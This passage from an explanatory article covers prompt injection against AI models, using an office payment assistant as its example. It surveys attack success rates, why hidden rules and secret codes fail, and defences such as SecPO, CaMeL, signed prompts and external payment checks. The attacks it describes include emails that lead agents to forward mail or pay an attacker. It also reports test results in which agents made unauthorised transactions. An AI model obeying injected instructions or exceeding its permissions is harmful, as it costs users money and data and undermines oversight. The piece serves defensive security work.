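The accounts office writes developer messages, so the fourth row is closest to its situation. The last row is reassuring because the model became much harder to attack without refusing noticeably more legitimate requests. Gandalf may be easier because it tests only whether the model keeps a password secret, while Tensor Trust also includes hijacking. The attacks may also differ in difficulty. Some training tasks resemble both games, so these gains may not carry over fully to unfamiliar rules.

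The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on the training tasks, with a bonus for success, and let them refine their attacks. Before training, the testers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks. After training, they succeeded on 11.7%, averaging 52 attempts per task, and on 7.1% when a second model also checked the replies. The trained model failed on only 0.4% of individual attempts, so a developer who saw only that figure would badly underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

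### A small chance, many times

Model developers now publish similar tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests for the two failures from Tensor Trust. One test checks whether a user can extract a secret from the system prompt, and the other checks whether a user can make the model say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition.

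More recent models rarely fail tests of this kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts the newer model's failure rates at 0.01% for direct attacks and 0.21% for indirect ones. Models from 2023 failed far more often. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.

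Whether 99.99% is enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

> chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to three of the failure rates:

| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Astra, direct) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
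| 0.21% (Astra, indirect) | 2.1% | 19% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 3.77% (Sol, indirect) | 32% | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A failure rate of 0.01% is one in 10,000, the same as the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN on the first try. The developer may have chosen an access code with 62 random bits, but if the model enforcing it fails once in 10,000 attempts, the code provides about as much protection as a PIN. Banks protect four-digit PINs by blocking the card after a few wrong guesses. The accounts office could similarly suspend an employee's access after several suspicious requests. With a 0.01% failure rate, the chance that any of five attempts succeeds is only 0.05%.

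Real attempts aren't independent. In tests where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, according to VentureBeat's report on the model's February 2026 system card. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 86% after only ten attempts. It overestimates the success rate when some situations are easy to attack and attacks almost always fail in others. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

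The formula can also be too optimistic. The 99.99% comes from one automated attacker, and a person might find something it missed. Once someone finds a text that works, reusing it may succeed almost every time.

An outsider can also spread the attempts across many companies. If a thousand similar assistants each read one malicious email, and each has a 0.21% chance of obeying it, about two will obey on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Counting failed attempts at any one company wouldn't reveal much, because each company would see only one. The 0.21% comes from OpenAI's test environments, though, and the rate in a real office could be higher or lower.

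### Would the rule still work if published?

The access code stops working if the developer publishes it. The developer can test each of the other instructions in the system prompt by applying Kerckhoffs's principle and asking whether the instruction would still work if every user and every fraudster had read it.

A rule about tone passes easily, because a fraudster learns nothing useful from reading that the office wants its assistant to write short, polite replies. The developer may want to keep the wording secret so that competitors can't copy it, but that has nothing to do with payments.

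Whether a refusal rule can work once it is public depends on how the developer writes it. A rule against discussing employees' salaries can, because knowing the rule doesn't entitle anyone to an answer. A list of forbidden words is weaker, since people who have read it can choose different words. Guo and colleagues give an example in which a model must never write "pixel". When asked to define the word, the model explains in detail what a "picture element" is, though it breaks the rule by also writing "pixels". Even if it had avoided the word, the rule would have been useless to a developer who wanted to prohibit the whole subject.

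Some refusal rules contain the information they are meant to protect. If the system prompt tells the assistant never to mention the planned takeover of a named supplier, anyone who extracts the rule learns about the takeover. The developer should leave that fact out of the context unless the assistant needs it for its work.

Whether a payment limit still works once people know it depends on its purpose. Suppose the assistant may not pay more than $5,000 without the finance manager's approval. A fraudster who knows this will ask for $4,900, but the limit still prevents a loss of $50,000 in a single payment. A second limit on the daily total would deal with repeated requests. But if the office uses the $5,000 limit to detect fraud, on the theory that false invoices tend to be large, it stops working once fraudsters know to stay below it.

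Even if the model didn't reveal the limit, someone could soon work it out by trying payments. If the limit could be any multiple of $100 up to $100,000, there are 1,000 possible values. Each attempt can rule out about half of the remaining values, whether or not the payment goes through, so ten attempts are enough to find the limit.

A model may not follow a rule even if the rule passes the publication test, and a long list of rules can make it harder for the model to comply. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes a stress test of five models with between one and 20 rules in the system message. The pass rate quickly approached zero as the number of rules rose. Those models are old now, but any model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would follow all 20 only 36% of the time. A developer who keeps adding hidden rules to catch the latest fraud may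 make the model less likely to follow the most important ones.

Openly stated rules can still greatly reduce unauthorised actions. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with confusing instructions and permissions, both with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The policy doesn't need to be secret, because someone who has read it still has to get the user's approval. But it didn't bring the rate to zero for either model, which is a reason to enforce the most important limits in ordinary code.

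### Developers that publish their prompts

Some developers have made their models' instructions public. Grok's developer published its system prompt, and a version of Claude 3's prompt was also public, so researchers could compare the prompts they extracted from these models with the public versions. OpenAI also publishes its *Model Spec*.

This is good evidence that a widely used product can work with much of its instruction text public, but weaker evidence about security. These companies can keep other safeguards outside the prompt, and nobody has compared attacks on the same product before and after publication. A general chatbot's prompt also has little in common with one that contains a payment code.

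OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes only some of the model's defences against prompt injection, because OpenAI says attackers would adapt if it described them all. It does disclose, for example, that after the model has used a connector, which gives it access to a service such as email, its browsing tool switches to stored copies of web pages. The model then can't send private data to an attacker by requesting a live page, even if the attacker knows about the switch.

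### When hiding a rule is worthwhile

Secrecy can make attackers work harder and leave more traces. It also stopped some of the attacks on MELON, the defence that relied on a hidden second request. The office could hide the exact pattern that triggers an invoice review, change it from time to time, and investigate senders who seem to be testing it.

Tensor Trust players reused the working attacks they could read, which gives some support for withholding details. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools might describe an attack's technique without showing its full text. However, breached players also used the same record of attacks to repair their defences. After they made changes, related attacks became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other players. Hiding the text might slow attackers, but it would also deprive defenders of useful information.

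A hidden rule also causes problems for honest people, because a supplier whose invoice keeps ending up in review can't correct it without knowing what is wrong. The accounts office might accept this if the rule only delays a payment until a person has checked it. The rule would then give the office an extra chance of catching fraud. If the rule leaked, the office would lose that chance but keep its published limits.

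## Checks that do not rely on the model keeping a secret

A published payment limit is only as reliable as whatever enforces it, and in the accounts office the model still enforces it. A developer can instead give outside text a role that its writer can't change, have a program verify trusted text before the model reads it, or restrict what the model can do. Each of these can work even against an attacker who has read the entire context, though they leave different decisions to the model.

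### A role that outside text can't leave

The markers that separate roles in a conversation can be reserved symbols, like the # sign that the mail software strips from emails. If the software that adds the markers is well written, it treats any marker typed in an email as ordinary text, so an outsider who knows every marker still can't end the mail section.

The model must then learn what the role means. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes StruQ, which gives untrusted data its own message type. StruQ's developers planted instructions in the data of half the training examples and left the rest clean, and the model learned to answer only the real request.

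Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five new tokens to put in front of the input as a defence that does not depend on secrecy. They assumed that the attacker knew even the numbers that represent the tokens. In their largest test, handwritten attacks succeeded 0.24% of the time, averaged over four small models, against more than 11% for three defences that relied on prompts. Attacks optimised by computer using the model's internals still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%. These attacks worked through text placed in the data, without anyone guessing or stealing a secret.

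### Training against stronger attacks

SecAlign, the successor to StruQ, trains a model on pairs of replies to text containing a planted instruction, where one reply ignores the instruction and the other obeys it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the Llama model trained with a later version, Meta-SecAlign.

Chen, Peng and colleagues blame two things for this. The first is that Meta-SecAlign trained only on weak attacks. In SecPO, a second model makes 240 attempts to find a good attack for each training example. The other problem is in the quantity that the training tries to increase:

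> margin = β × [log(π(*y*₊ | *x*′) / *r*(*y*₊)) − log(π(*y*₋ | *x*′) / *r*(*y*₋))]

Here *x*′ is the text with the planted instruction, *y*₊ is the reply that ignores it and *y*₋ is the reply that obeys it. π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and *r* is the probability that the original, undefended model gives the same reply. Comparing π with *r* keeps the model in training close to the original, so that it stays good at ordinary work. But Meta-SecAlign calculates *r* from *x*′, and the original model tends to obey the planted instruction, so the comparison pulls the model in training back towards obedience. SecPO calculates *r* from the clean text instead, so the target is a model that behaves as if the attack weren't there.

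Both changes mattered. On Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, one adaptive attack in an instruction-following test succeeded 93.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Training on the stronger attacks lowered this to 60.9%, and changing *r* as well lowered it to 13.3%. The results for the same model working as an agent were:

| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, standard attack succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
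| AgentDojo, adaptive attack succeeded within 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, a set of 1,838 strong fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody attacked | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The second row uses the 80 combinations and the search method of Nasr and colleagues, so 8.8% is seven cases. GPT-5.5 failed on 20.8% of the DTaP cases, though with different software around it. These are still the developers' own tests, but Chen, Peng and colleagues used attack methods that weren't part of the model's training and gave the attacker many attempts.

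Most of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also finished that task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

SecPO assumes that the application labels every piece of untrusted text correctly and that the user is honest. It does not protect against an employee who wants an unauthorised payment, because the employee's messages arrive in the trusted role. It also does not protect against false information, such as a wrong bank account on an invoice, because such information contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

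### Signatures that a program checks

A developer can also keep the secret but move it out of the context. Suppose the application stores its system prompt in a database. When the developer approves the prompt, a program computes a tag from it:

> tag = MAC(key, origin ‖ text)

A program can check its prompt with a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed from the text and a key that only the program holds. Before each request, the program computes the tag again and refuses to send the prompt to the model if the new tag differs from the original. Somebody who extracts the whole context might get the tag but not the key, and the tag is of no use with any other text. An ordinary hash wouldn't be enough, because an intruder who could edit both the prompt and its hash could compute a new one.

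*A2AS*, a proposed security framework for agents by Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), includes such a check, called "authenticated prompts". It computes a hash from each message's content, origin and other details, and the application can reject and log any message with the wrong hash before the model reads it. Neelou and colleagues compare this to signing requests between programs with HMAC. FATH also used HMAC, but it put the resulting tags in the context and relied on the model to sort its answers under them.

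Signatures protect integrity as NIST's glossary defines it, which concerns improper modification of information. They are useful if someone might tamper with a stored prompt or a message sent between programs. They also need the usual protection against replay.

These signatures do very little about a malicious email, as one of the framework's own examples shows. An assistant fetches 1,337 emails, one of which tells it to forward mail to an attacker. The application wraps the whole batch in a tag with an integrity hash, which is correct because nobody altered the emails after they arrived. The model detects the attack and leaves it out of its report, but it does so because of a written warning in the context. The signature correctly records where the text came from, but handling the malicious instruction still depends on the model. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret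 such warnings differently, and they report no tests of the framework.

Another part of A2AS, the "behaviour certificate", doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. It lists what an agent may do, and code around the agent enforces the list. For an assistant that processes invoices, A2AS suggests read-only access, so that the assistant can't schedule a payment even if text in an invoice leads it to try.

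### A plan that emails can't change

Read-only access is too strict for an assistant that is supposed to pay bills. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, allows more by separating the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted text. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. If an employee asked it to pay the stationery supplier's latest invoice, it would work roughly like this:

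1. A planning model reads the request, but none of the mail, and writes a short program. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the details, it calls a second model, which reads the email but has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter stores each detail with a label recording where it came from and who may see it.
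4. Before the payment, a policy written in ordinary code checks the details and their labels. It might allow payments only to accounts in the supplier register and ask a person about any others.

The labels correct a weakness in Willison's original design. In that design, an email couldn't add a step to the plan, but it could make the second model return the wrong address or account number, and the plan would then send a document or payment to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes this flaw and calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen that claims strong guarantees.

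The main guarantee, as stated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that the system's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan has branches, untrusted data can affect which one the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds however persuasive the email is, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. Any further protection comes from the policies the developer has written.

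### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

CaMeL can stop nearly all attacks, but it can also greatly reduce the share of tasks a model completes. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash against two sets of attacks, which succeeded 50.4% and 34.7% of the time without a defence and 0.3% of the time with CaMeL. With no attack, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed from 63.2% to 28.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fairly old model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their own extension of CaMeL on five models and found that the drop in completed tasks tended to be smaller for more capable models, and was modest for the strongest ones.

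The loss of usefulness also depends on the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with and without them. The system blocked every attack when the policies were on, but its usefulness fell sharply. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. A developer therefore needs the policies as well as the fixed plan, because the plan alone won't stop an attacker from changing the account number.

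Some tasks don't fit the design. If the finance manager asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord asks for in an email, no planner can write the steps without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that two-model designs can't solve such tasks without giving up the isolation. In the reruns without policies, a planning model that had to follow a file's instructions wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, which handed control back to whoever wrote the file. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation similarly involved a payment made on a document's instructions, a case that CaMeL's developers had placed outside the threats they meant to cover.

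Combining several protected agents can make them vulnerable again. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, and each ran its own copy of CaMeL without policies. The task was to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, including an order that an attacker had planted in the database, so it emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

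Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair. Protecting each agent separately therefore provided most of the benefit in practice, but it did not guarantee the security of the whole system.

Reliance on people is another limit. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that users who are constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

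Willison also argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failure by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Chen, Peng and colleagues reply that their results weaken the case against relying on models, and point out that sandboxes, which were supposed to offer guarantees, have failed too. They recommend using both models and sandboxes. For payments, Willison's argument seems stronger, since seven of the 80 adaptive attacks succeeded even against SecPO's model, and a limit in the payment software would have applied to all 80.

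### Taking the payment code out of the context

OWASP's 2025 entry on system prompt leakage treats applications that leave authorisation to the model as the main danger, and disclosure of the prompt as secondary. It says developers must not delegate critical controls to a model, and that these checks need to be deterministic and auditable. If tasks require different levels of access, it recommends separate agents, each with only the permissions it needs.

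The accounts office can follow this advice with a small payment service, an ordinary program between the assistant and the bank:

1. An employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice. The assistant sends the service a proposal containing the supplier, the account number and the amount.
2. The service gets the employee's identity from the login session and checks whether that person may request payments. It ignores anything the model writes about who is asking.
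3. It compares the account number with the supplier register and the amount with the payment limits.
4. If the payment needs approval, the service shows its exact details to the finance manager on a separate screen, where the manager types the code.
5. The service checks the code, pays, and tells the assistant only whether the payment went through.

The code never enters the model's context, so extracting the prompt can't reveal it. This holds only if the manager never types the code into the chat, so the service needs its own screen. The approval also has to apply only to that one payment, or an attacker could have the details changed after the manager approved them.

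The payment service compares the code exactly and can lock after three wrong entries. A random six-digit code would then give a guesser three chances in a million, and the model's failure rate would no longer affect the check. Taking the employee's identity from the session is like using the headers in which browsers report where a request came from, since both give the deciding program a fact that the attacker's text can't alter.

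The rule about invoices for round sums can move to the service as well. Nobody could then extract it from the model, though senders could still infer it from delays. If the model has a data role, the application can put emails there. Otherwise, it can keep using a fresh boundary marker.

An email can still take over the assistant in this design and make it propose a false payment, write a misleading summary or leave out an urgent message. The manager may also approve a false invoice because it looks genuine. The supplier register needs protection too, since a fraudster who gets a new account number into it has passed one of the checks. Letting the assistant edit the register would remove much of the design's protection.

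### Planning for an injection that succeeds

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list that replaced "System Prompt Leakage" with a broader category, "Hidden Context Exposure". This covers system prompts, developer instructions, policy information and tool descriptions, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. Developers should assume that attackers can discover all of this context, keep credentials and other secrets out of it, and never use it as the only authorisation control.

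The wider category would include the original email assistant's boundary markers. The advice to keep secrets out of hidden context, taken literally, would rule out even a marker that expires after one request. Such a marker is much less risky than a permanent password, but it shouldn't be the only thing preventing a payment.

Prompt injection remains first on OWASP's top ten list of LLM risks, although it wouldn't make the list if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says companies already work hard to stop it, so fewer clear cases become public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP recommends designing the surrounding system to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. Excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose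 from sixth place to third.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) starts from a similar assumption. It explains that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025, an email that looked like routine office correspondence, and it worked in half of OpenAI's tests. Filters that classify incoming text usually miss these attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

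OpenAI looks for dangerous combinations of a source, which is a way to influence the model, and a sink, which is an action that can do harm. An attacker needs both. Reading an email is a source, and opening a web address is a sink if the address can carry private data to someone else. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action and tells the assistant to find another way.

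OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls would apply to a person in the same job. In many accounts offices, a new clerk has a spending limit and needs a second signature to pay an unfamiliar supplier. The payment service can apply both rules to the assistant.
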